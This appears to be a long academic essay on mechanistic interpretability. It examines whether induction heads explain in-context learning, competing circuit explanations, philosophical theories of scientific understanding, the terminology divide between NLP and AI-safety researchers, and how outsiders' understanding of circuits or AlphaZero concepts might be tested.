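Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs together form a compact code for a task. Adding this code to a model's computation can make it perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples. To find such heads, the researchers took these steps:

1. They averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals.
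2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
3. They put the averaged output back into the model as it read a shuffled prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The study examined 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But a head that ranked high on one measure usually ranked fairly high on the other, so removing the best induction heads also removes some of the function-vector mechanism. Earlier studies had not allowed for this.

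Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by sparing the top 2% of the other group when they removed one. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing heads at random, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. The smallest model relied about equally on both groups for few-shot learning, which helps explain why studies of small models had pointed to induction.

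Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by exact copying, then argued that these same heads did the more abstract work. Yin and Steinhardt also selected induction heads by how well they match random tokens exactly, so their ablations test that argument fairly, even if a defender of the 2022 claim replies that it was about loose matching. The ablations would miss a head that matches only loosely, and therefore leave open whether other heads do something that resembles induction.

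### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw them appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that models learn the simpler induction mechanism first and build the more complex function-vector mechanism from it.

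Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by discouraging copying from the start of training. Training normally adjusts the weights to improve the prediction of every token. They skipped this adjustment for each token that a model could have predicted by finding an earlier copy of the same two-token sequence, which excluded 31.7% of the training text. They called the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once, and compared a model of about a billion parameters trained this way with one trained normally.

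| | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, after 5,000 of 19,900 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever scored above 80% on prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, which skipped the same number of tokens at random, repeated random tokens correctly 93.5% of the time, so the loss of copying came from which tokens were skipped, not how many. The last row of the table matters because some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can score well by copying it. When the researchers prevented this on three tasks that involve whole sentences, the normal model's score fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

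The HAPAX model never went through the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues described, but it learned the tasks at about the same time as the normal model. Function-vector heads formed in it and contributed to its answers. These results weaken the idea that models need a burst of induction heads before they can learn from examples. They don't refute it, because one strong prefix-matching head remained and the suppression was incomplete. The main comparison uses one training run of each kind, although two further pairs of runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. Accuracy was low throughout, so harder kinds of in-context learning could develop differently.

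Şahin and colleagues can also explain why the loss measure was misleading. If a third of the tokens late in a text repeat earlier phrases, and copying lowers the loss on those tokens by 1.8 while nothing else improves, the average loss still falls by 0.6, and the model seems to have become better at using context in general. When the team counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden improvement disappeared, and the two models did not differ significantly.

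### How much induction heads explain

The division of labour also varies between models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compares a standard model of 3 billion parameters with two alternatives. One grew from four layers by repeatedly duplicating layers during training, and the other runs through some of its layers twice. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt would expect. But the two alternatives relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers.

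Even copying depends on more than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in eight small open models. Removing the strongest one made the models worse at completing copied sequences, but removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching heads", which help a model identify which hidden set of rules produced a sequence. Switching them off made the induction heads worse at learning from the sequence.

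Under CUP, specialists understand how transformers repeat text, although their explanation is incomplete. They understand less well why predictions improve over a long passage, and induction heads don't give them an understanding of few-shot learning. The theory is as intelligible now as it was in 2022, and only the evidence has changed. A concept can be easy to use and still explain less than its users believe. Ease of use may have made it tempting to extend induction heads to few-shot learning, since "find something similar and copy what came next" sounds like a description of learning from examples.

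This also shows why CUP needs its condition about evidence. Krenn and colleagues quote an earlier, shorter version of the criterion, under which scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. By that standard, researchers could have claimed to understand few-shot learning in 2022.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

More than one explanation can fit all the evidence equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by testing that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also test separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first",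 and output 1 if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues applied both of the field's usual strategies to the XOR network. The first is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. Many different parts reproduced the behaviour without error, and each allowed several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. Researchers test the match by swapping values, much as in activation patching. For example, the answer for the inputs 1 and 0 is 1. If the algorithm's "both are 1" step received the value it has for the inputs 1 and 1, the answer should change to 0. Swapping the activations of the corresponding neurons should change the network's answer in the same way. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

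These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little evidence that could rule out an explanation. A language model has far more inputs to test, but it also has far more candidate circuits, too many to check them all. The problem has also come up outside such toy examples. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups gave contradictory explanations of how the same model performed an algorithmic task, and both appeared valid.

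CUP requires each explanation to be internally consistent, but not consistent with its rivals, so in such cases both groups could claim to understand the model. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting both explanations, provided that each lets people predict or control the network. The alternative is to demand stricter tests, or several kinds of evidence at once. De Regt would probably accept the first option, since he judges understanding by what people can do with a theory.

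Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps, layer by layer, as well as its outputs. They argue that every network has a single ideal explanation of this kind. Méloux and colleagues show that the kinds of tests researchers now use, including a test of intermediate steps, may fail to identify that explanation. Their result does not disprove Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that it exists.

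### Other standards for explaining AI

Philosophers and scientists had already applied de Regt's ideas to AI, but mostly to other questions. Krenn and colleagues ask how AI can help scientists understand nature, and Thompson asks what neural networks can explain about brains. Neither discusses circuits. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, writes about understanding AI systems themselves, but is concerned with simplified stand-ins for a model and methods that explain single predictions rather than circuits.

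Páez argues against philosophers who think a full list of a network's weights, along with its input, explains its output in Hempel's sense. One objection is that such a list contains only particular facts and no general law. That seems right, and it fits the experience of circuit researchers, who have every weight and still lack an explanation. The other objection is that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many settings would give equally good predictions. This objection doesn't apply to anyone who can read the weights directly from the model's files.

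Páez proposes to replace explanation with understanding, and to judge understanding by how successfully someone uses the system. This is a substantial change to de Regt's account, which requires scientists to be able to use a theory. Someone can use an AI system successfully for years without any theory of what goes on inside it, so by Páez's standard, understanding may not require circuits at all.

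The works that do discuss circuits judge them by other standards. Kästner and Crook recommend studying AI systems as biologists study organisms, by taking them apart, locating each function and intervening. They aim to explain how a system's parts work together as a whole, and their main example is research published in *Distill*, the online journal where Olah and colleagues developed their ideas about circuits. That aim is more ambitious than CUP, which someone can satisfy one phenomenon at a time. But they share some of de Regt's concern with the audience, because they treat a system as opaque only relative to what a particular person knows and wants to know.

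Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw them from four philosophical traditions and apply them to circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and two other methods. Several of the virtues have a formula. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E gives to the data researchers already had when they devised it, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that came later. Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation ties results together:

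co-explanation(E) = log [P(all results | E) / product of P(each result | E)]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two results a probability of 0.5, but implies that they occur together or not at all. The probability of both is then 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the score is log 2. An explanation that treats the results as unrelated scores zero.

These distinctions describe the history of induction heads better than CUP does. The 2022 explanation was accurate on its original data but less fruitful when others applied it to few-shot tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. Broadening "induction head" to include function-vector heads could rescue the 2022 claim, but if the term covered every head that uses context, the claim would hardly rule anything out.

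Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which use an explanation of a model's mechanism to prove a guarantee about its performance.

De Regt values unification and simplicity because they help particular scientists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat them as signs of truth, whoever is reading, so a whole community can be wrong about what it values. They can therefore criticise a community for liking the wrong explanations, which de Regt can do only by pointing to failed predictions. Their view also needs more defence. Thompson quotes a comparison between a fixed preference for simplicity and a broken thermometer that always reads zero, since neither responds to what is there. If the true account of a language model is complicated, a preference for simple circuits will lead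 researchers away from it.

### Whose understanding?

As Lawler objected, CUP doesn't specify whose understanding counts. This matters little for induction heads, because anyone with the skills can look for them in an open model, but it matters a lot for the Dallas circuit, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public. Specialists elsewhere can follow the diagram and may find the theory behind it as intelligible as Anthropic's researchers do, but they can't repeat the experiments. So Anthropic's team understands how Claude completed the sentence, provided its experiments are sound, and everyone else has good reason to believe that the team does.

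Correcting the 2022 claim depended on wider access to models. Anthropic made the claim, and Yin and Steinhardt, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested it on public models. These included Pythia, for which they could also examine versions saved during training. Şahin and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University, trained their own models from scratch. Outsiders could not have done either study on a company's unreleased model. The results also may not apply to such a model, because the three models that Kapl and colleagues compared relied on induction heads to different degrees even though they had learned from the same text in the same order.

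## Has the vocabulary divided AI researchers from one another?

The researchers who corrected the 2022 claim about induction heads had open models to test and already knew the vocabulary. Many people with equal technical skill had learned a different vocabulary. In natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language, researchers were looking inside neural networks years before anyone described an induction head. They can program, train networks and follow the mathematics. If they couldn't understand mechanistic interpretability, its vocabulary would be an obvious possible cause.

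### How one subject got two communities

People have inspected networks for almost as long as they have trained them. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, suggest that the first mechanistic study was arguably the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training networks. The paper examined every weight and activation of a network to work out which rules it had learned.

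Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, tell the later history from the perspective of NLP interpretability, a field in which both had published by 2019. By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of what networks had learned about language. One common method was probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on a network's activations to see whether it can predict a property, such as a word's part of speech. In 2018 these researchers started their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, gave interpretability its own track.

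Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image networks. Researchers usually explained those networks with heat maps of the pixels that mattered most, but many had stopped trusting the maps. Olah wanted a name that would persuade skeptics to look again, and he recalls a senior colleague at Google who dismissed all interpretability because of the maps. Circuits were a new approach to image networks, but when members of his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already pursuing much the same goals.

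The people who followed them into the subject often came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether. Many feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all, because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know that this community existed, and the reading lists in its beginners' guides often went back only to 2021 or 2022.

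By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found, people were using "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

1. Narrow technical: research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
2. Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals.
3. Narrow cultural: any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work.
4. Broad cultural: all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

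Suppose an NLP researcher removes attention heads from a model to find out which ones track grammar. The study would be mechanistic in every sense except the one that depends on who wrote it. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper that used it to edit facts in a model, but he did not class that paper as mechanistic. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

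### Complaints about reinvention

NLP researchers began to complain publicly in 2023. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of work on its subject. Andreas wrote that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Besides worrying about credit, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders inherit many of the criticisms that probes had already faced. By 2019, probing researchers had learned that, without careful controls, many probes appeared to find more information in random representations than in trained ones. Someone who had read that research would have been less surprised that an automatic system could find convincing labels for units trained on a random copy of GPT-2.

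Stephen Casper, himself a member of the AI safety community, made a more detailed complaint the same year. His main example was two terms, "superposition", for a network's use of overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons, and "polysemanticity", for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Casper argued that researchers had studied the same problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012, and had produced enough work to fill a survey by 2022. A 2016 paper had also already used "superposition" for the way a word's several meanings combine in the list of numbers that represents it.

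Casper thought the new terms may have caused "a type of generational isolation", and said that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him. He had also often heard people in the safety community advise junior researchers to start on projects instead of spending much time on the literature, which would isolate them even if the terms were the same.

His example illustrates polysemanticity better than superposition. Suppose two neurons encode an object's size and brightness, and the first neuron's activation is size plus brightness while the second's is size minus brightness. Both neurons respond to both properties, so the representation is entangled. But there are as many neurons as properties, and a later layer can recover both exactly. Half the sum of the two activations is the size, and half the difference is the brightness. Superposition is the narrower claim that a network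 represents more features than it has neurons, in which case no later layer can recover every combination of features exactly.

Reviewers can easily blur this distinction. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define polysemanticity as one neuron encoding several features "to accommodate the model's limited number of neurons". This definition assumes one explanation of polysemanticity, which doesn't fit the example of size and brightness.

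### What the newer terms add

Activation patching has had several names. Christopher Potts of Stanford University traces its history in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a comic song about the field's quarrels. As far as he knows, Vig and colleagues were the first to develop it for neural networks, in 2020. Potts's collaborator Atticus Geiger independently reinvented it, and their group published just afterwards. A 2022 paper called a version of it "causal tracing", and a 2023 paper seems to have coined "activation patching". Heimersheim and Nanda list four alternative names in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).

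Sparse autoencoders are also related to older methods such as sparse coding, which rebuilds each list of numbers from a few directions chosen out of a large set. To Potts's knowledge, a 2017 method called SPINE was the first to apply sparse autoencoders to learned representations of language. SPINE built on course notes from 2011.

| Older term | Newer term | What is the same | What the newer term adds |
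|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Superposition | Several properties share the same neurons | A reason for the sharing: there are more features than neurons, and few occur together |
| Causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention | Activation patching | Researchers replace activations with those from another input and measure the effect | Mainly breadth, since many writers also use it for setting activations to zero or adding noise |
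| Skip connections | Residual stream | The network adds each layer's output to its input | A view of the running sum as a shared channel, which lets specialists ask what one component writes and a much later one reads |
| Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder features | A few directions from a large set approximate each list of numbers | A trained encoder that picks the directions in one step, and the use of those directions as parts of circuits |

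The terms for patching aren't exact synonyms. Causal mediation analysis is a general framework for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, and patching is one way to apply it to a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for interpretability methods, reserves "interchange intervention" for swaps between two real inputs.

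### What got lost with the older framework

A researcher can patch in two directions. One is to run the model on a normal prompt and replace a head's output with its output on an altered prompt. The other is to run the altered prompt and restore the head's normal output. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived patching again from causal mediation analysis and showed that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

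effect of replacing = effect of restoring + interaction

In a hypothetical task, either of two heads is enough for the right answer, and the altered prompt switches both off. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Replacing the first head's output has no effect, because the second head still works, but restoring the first head alone raises the score from 0 to 1. The interaction is therefore −1, and a researcher who only replaces outputs will conclude that the first head doesn't matter. If the answer requires both heads, replacing one head's output lowers the score from 1 to 0 while restoring one has no effect, so the interaction is +1.

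The same problem occurs in real models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 medium by each effect. In one task, the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The altered prompts differed substantially from the originals, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. On a test of grammatical agreement, where the two prompts differed by a single word, the correlation was 0.996.

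Statisticians had described such interactions by 2013. Vig and colleagues took their method from that literature, but they found that the two effects were nearly equal on their own prompts and then explicitly assumed that there were no interactions. Later researchers rarely questioned the assumption. Heimersheim and Nanda noticed that the two directions can disagree, and explained that some circuits need only one of two parts while others need both. They had worked out an important special case in their own terms, without the general theory. Here the most useful unread work was in statistics, so reading more NLP papers would have helped only if those papers led researchers back to it.

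### In defence of new names

Several readers objected to Casper's argument. One replied that restating a known idea can be productive because nobody sees everything that follows from what they already know. Another said that scientific groups constantly study the same thing under different names, and that the names can help keep different interpretations apart. He wanted examples of people presenting a result as new when another paper already contained it. Casper agreed that reframing can help, but didn't see what anyone had gained from it with superposition.

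Another exchange concerned causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about circuits. A reader suspected that its developers had overlooked closely related work by Geiger and others. One developer replied that they knew the work well and considered their own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. Without the citation, readers had no reference to follow to the related work.

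"Residual stream" is the best example of a productive new name. Every engineer who built transformers knew about skip connections, but treating the sum they carry as a shared channel led Elhage and colleagues to virtual weights and helped specialists reason about components many layers apart. "Superposition" was also useful because it added a hypothesis that researchers can test. The five names for patching are harder to defend.

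The newcomers contributed findings as well as vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads interact, whereas earlier studies had examined single heads. This excited NLP researchers too. Charities concerned with AI risk gave millions of dollars in grants, and students wanted to join. Many NLP researchers then began to call their own work mechanistic, partly to show that they were part of the conversation.

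### The divide in 2025 and 2026

The two communities now do a good deal of work together. Casper and Nanda both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. *MIB*, a benchmark that compares methods on the same tasks, has 23 authors, including Belinkov, Wiegreffe and Iván Arcuschin. Arcuschin later helped to propose a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. A supervised method from research on causal abstraction did best on the benchmark at finding where a model represents a particular concept, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. BlackboxNLP then based a competition on the benchmark, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports.

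The label "mechanistic interpretability" has also spread. The 2024 survey by Mueller and colleagues originally had "Causal Interpretability" in its subtitle. When they presented it at an NLP conference in March 2026, its subtitle included "Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP", according to Underline's *EACL 2026 Main Conference* (2026). An ACL publication, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also has the term in its title. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, invited any paper that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it. This scope is close to the term's broad technical meaning and would have covered most probing studies of the 2010s.

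Some separation remains. BlackboxNLP held its ninth workshop in October 2026 and still describes its aims in terms of psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as machine learning (BlackboxNLP, 2026). In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still introduced probes and attribution methods as tools that may complement or replace mechanistic analysis and that come from the "broader" NLP and representation learning communities.

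Potts describes a newer dispute, between supporters of sparse autoencoders and supporters of causal methods such as patching. He says that from about May 2024 to March 2025, people often used "mech-interp" to mean only sparse autoencoders. He also thinks that criticism of these tools had little effect until influential insiders joined in. Potts's group develops a rival method, so he isn't neutral, but the benchmark results partly support his doubts about sparse autoencoders. If he is right about how the field responded, even critics who knew the vocabulary well struggled to be heard.

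### Words, skills or reading

A lack of skills explains very little of the split between the two communities. NLP researchers took up circuit methods, and the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. Researchers from either community could predict the effect of patching the Eiffel Tower activations into the Colosseum prompt, whether they call it activation patching or an interchange intervention, so the idea is intelligible to both by de Regt's criterion for intelligibility (CIT).

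Unfamiliar terms are a small obstacle once researchers are talking to each other. *MIB*, for example, explains the difference between the two patching terms in a footnote. Terms matter more when someone is searching for work they don't yet know about. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 publications from 2024 in the Web of Science database under "Interpretable Machine Learning", but only 23 when they combined "Mechanistic Interpretability" with "Machine Learning". They explain that many researchers on related topics may not know the label, and that databases don't list the blogs and forums where much of the work appeared.

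AI researchers were divided mainly because they didn't read each other's work, and publishing in separate venues contributed more to this than using different terms. Casper thought Olah's group knew about the entanglement research in 2020, when they mentioned it without a citation. The new terms hadn't hidden that research from them, but a student who learned only "superposition" had little reason to search for "entanglement". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers usually settle disagreements over terms by discussing them in shared venues, and they warn that a shared label can make two communities look more united than they are.

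A glossary and a better reading list would therefore solve much of the problem for researchers from neighbouring fields. The split isn't evidence of how hard circuits are to understand without technical training, because both communities had that training.

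## Can outsiders come to understand circuits, and how would one tell?

NLP researchers could take up circuit methods because they already knew how to program and train neural networks. Doctors, judges and most other people who rely on language models lack that background. Testing whether they can understand circuits requires a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on how confident they feel.

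### Grading understanding by what people can do

De Regt helped design such a measure. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) treats understanding as an ability that other people can observe. Teachers find out whether students understand pendulums by asking questions, without examining the students' brains. Barman and colleagues would apply the same standard to people, AI systems, and people aided by AI systems.

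Unlike CUP, the new framework asks to what degree a particular agent understands a phenomenon. It grades three abilities:

1. The agent has a sufficiently complete picture of the phenomenon. What-questions test this, such as "What is the charge of the electron?"
2. The agent can produce explanations that are consistent and fit the evidence. Why-questions test this. They can ask about a single fact, a contrast (why did this patient recover and not that one?) or a resemblance (why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate?).
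3. The agent can work out how things would differ in a wide range of other circumstances. What-if questions test this. For a weight bouncing on a spring, one might ask what a stiffer spring would do, or what would happen if the spring broke.

The third ability is close to what CIT describes, because it is the ability to foresee consequences. Barman and colleagues let the examiner give some questions more weight than others, which affects the score. Suppose a test has ten questions of each kind, and a reader gets nine what-questions, four why-questions and two what-if questions right. With equal weights, the score is 15 out of 30, or 50%. If a why-question counts double and a what-if question triple, it is 23 out of 60, or 38%. Barman and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no agreed pass mark.

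They want experts in each field to write the questions, vary their form and difficulty, and keep the answers off the internet. In circuit research, the experts' own answers may be wrong. In 2022, for example, they might have marked it correct to say that induction heads explain few-shot learning. But many what-if questions about a network don't need an expert's opinion, because anyone with access to the weights can remove a head, run the model and see what happens.

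*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) holds that understanding is having a compact mental model, rather than an ability, and that explaining well and answering what-if questions are only signs of it. These signs are reliable because people, at least, find it hard to keep giving good answers without such a model. The two views therefore lead to much the same questions for testing human outsiders, but they may lead to different judgments about someone who answers with a chatbot's help. Barman and colleagues can count the person and the chatbot together as one agent, but an examiner who wants to know what the person understands has to take the chatbot away.

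### Testing whether teaching worked

Krenn and colleagues proposed a different test, in which a teacher explains a theory to a student and a referee questions both. Under this test, the teacher understands the theory if the referee can't tell their explanations apart. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher with a slow student would fail, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. They propose testing the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and testing the teacher separately. The rise in the student's score indicates how much understanding the teacher passed on.

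Testing outsiders before and after an explanation suits them well, because what matters is how much that explanation improves their understanding. But their second score can also rise because they have become used to the type of question. A comparison group that gets a different lesson, or none, would show how much of the rise is due to this familiarity.

### Taxi drivers, mechanics and shipyard owners

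A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it all day but have no idea what to do when it breaks down. *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) builds on de Regt's theory to account for such cases. It compares using an artefact to achieve a practical aim with using a theory to explain a phenomenon, and defines technological understanding as the ability to recognise how to use the artefact for that aim. Its criterion for an intelligible artefact, which closely follows CIT, is that users can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating it without operating it.

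*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) distinguishes three contexts by what is already settled. In operation, both the aim and the artefact are given, as when someone drives a car to work. In design, the aim is given and someone has to create the artefact. In innovation, neither is given, and someone has to see that a certain kind of device could meet a certain need, as when people realised that radar technology could heat food.

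Each context has its own what-if questions. An operator should know what happens when conditions change, for example how to brake in time on a wet road. A designer should know what happens when the parts change, such as how replacing a red laser with a blue one affects a machine's accuracy. An innovator should be able to judge whether the artefact would still be suitable if the aim changed. The boundaries are not strict, since a crane driver has to know how the angle of the slings affects the maximum safe load, which is partly a question about how the crane works.

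De Jong and De Haro say that their account applies directly to physical artefacts but needs more work before it covers software. Circuits raise a further difficulty, because their definition of an artefact requires a designed object and nobody designs a circuit. The language model is the closest thing to an artefact here, and knowledge of its circuits is one kind of insight into how it works.

### What-if questions about an induction head

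With that adjustment, the three contexts suggest questions like these:

| Context | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | You paste in a list of invented codes, each followed by an invented name, and then repeat one of the codes. What is the model likely to write next? | The name that followed the code, although neither appeared in its training text |
| Operation | What if that code was in the list twice, with different names? | Either name; simple induction gives no reason to prefer one |
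| Design | What if someone removes the previous-token head? | The induction head can no longer find its target |
| Design | What if someone removes it but keeps every head's attention shares as they were? | Induction still works, because the removed head matters only through those shares |
| Innovation | You used induction heads to trace text copied from the prompt. What if you now want to trace text memorised in training? | They are the wrong tool, because they look for matches within the prompt |
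| Innovation | What if a company wants to use them to predict how well a large model learns from a few examples? | A poor choice, because removing them barely affects few-shot accuracy in larger models |

Someone who has used chatbots a lot could probably answer the first two questions without having heard of induction heads, so a right answer shows that the person understands the model's behaviour, but not that they understand the circuit. The design questions are much harder to answer without knowing the mechanism. The fourth is especially useful because someone who has only memorised "induction needs a previous-token head" will get it wrong.

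Of the innovation questions, the fifth requires only one fact about the mechanism, which takes a sentence to explain. The last requires knowledge of experimental findings, and someone who could draw the whole circuit from memory might still get it wrong. An outsider could therefore do better on these two questions than on the third and fourth.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Specialists' terms can put outsiders off, and those that sound familiar can also mislead them. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives the example of "language model", which suggests to non-specialists that the system captures meaning, intentions or social context. "Reasoning" has a similar problem, since one influential paper used it for text that a model produces before its final answer. Researchers can benefit from the everyday meaning of such a word and fall back on the technical one when somebody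 objects.

Several words in the vocabulary of circuits have familiar meanings that can mislead outsiders. Unlike an electronic circuit, a neural circuit has no designer. A head that "attends" to the word "Dallas" gives that position a large share in a weighted average, which isn't concentration in the ordinary sense. Nobody put a network's "features" there on purpose, as a manufacturer does with a product's features. Readers who think they already know these words have no reason to look them up, as they would an unfamiliar term.

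Metaphors can also help. De Regt, Smedinga and Cienki have studied metaphors as tools for understanding in both expert and popular articles on epigenetics. On the podcast Brain Inspired in November 2025, De Regt discussed how public understanding differs from expert understanding.

The metaphor of a "residual stream" can both help and mislead outsiders. Because a stream carries things along, an outsider might rightly guess that later layers can pick up what earlier ones put in. Each token position has its own stream, and only attention heads move information between them, but an outsider might expect the contents to drift from one word to the next. Specialists use the same metaphor, but they can check its implications against the running sum it describes. An outsider who knows only the metaphor can't tell which implications to trust. A few what-if questions would show which ones they had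 accepted.

### Four grandmasters and a chess program

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from inside a neural network comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions at the time.

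Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, as many circuit researchers do with features. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with clearly worse ones and looked for a direction, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which activations were higher at every step of the preferred continuation. For concepts describing something the program avoids, they reversed the comparison.

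They then filtered the results twice to find concepts that were both teachable and new to people. First, they kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system play similar positions better. Second, they kept it only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

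The teaching had three phases, much like the test that Barman and colleagues propose. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

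| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later. On this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. A grandmaster called an idea in another puzzle for the same concept "not natural".

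With only four puzzles per concept, a single lucky guess changes a score by 25 percentage points. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses in whole puzzles, a standard error calculated across the 13 concepts in the usual way can't be lower than about 0.3. The average gain would still be more than two and a half times that, so there probably was a real improvement, but it is much less certain than the reported figures suggest.

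It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. Differences in difficulty between the puzzles may also have affected the results. The score can also miss partial understanding. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

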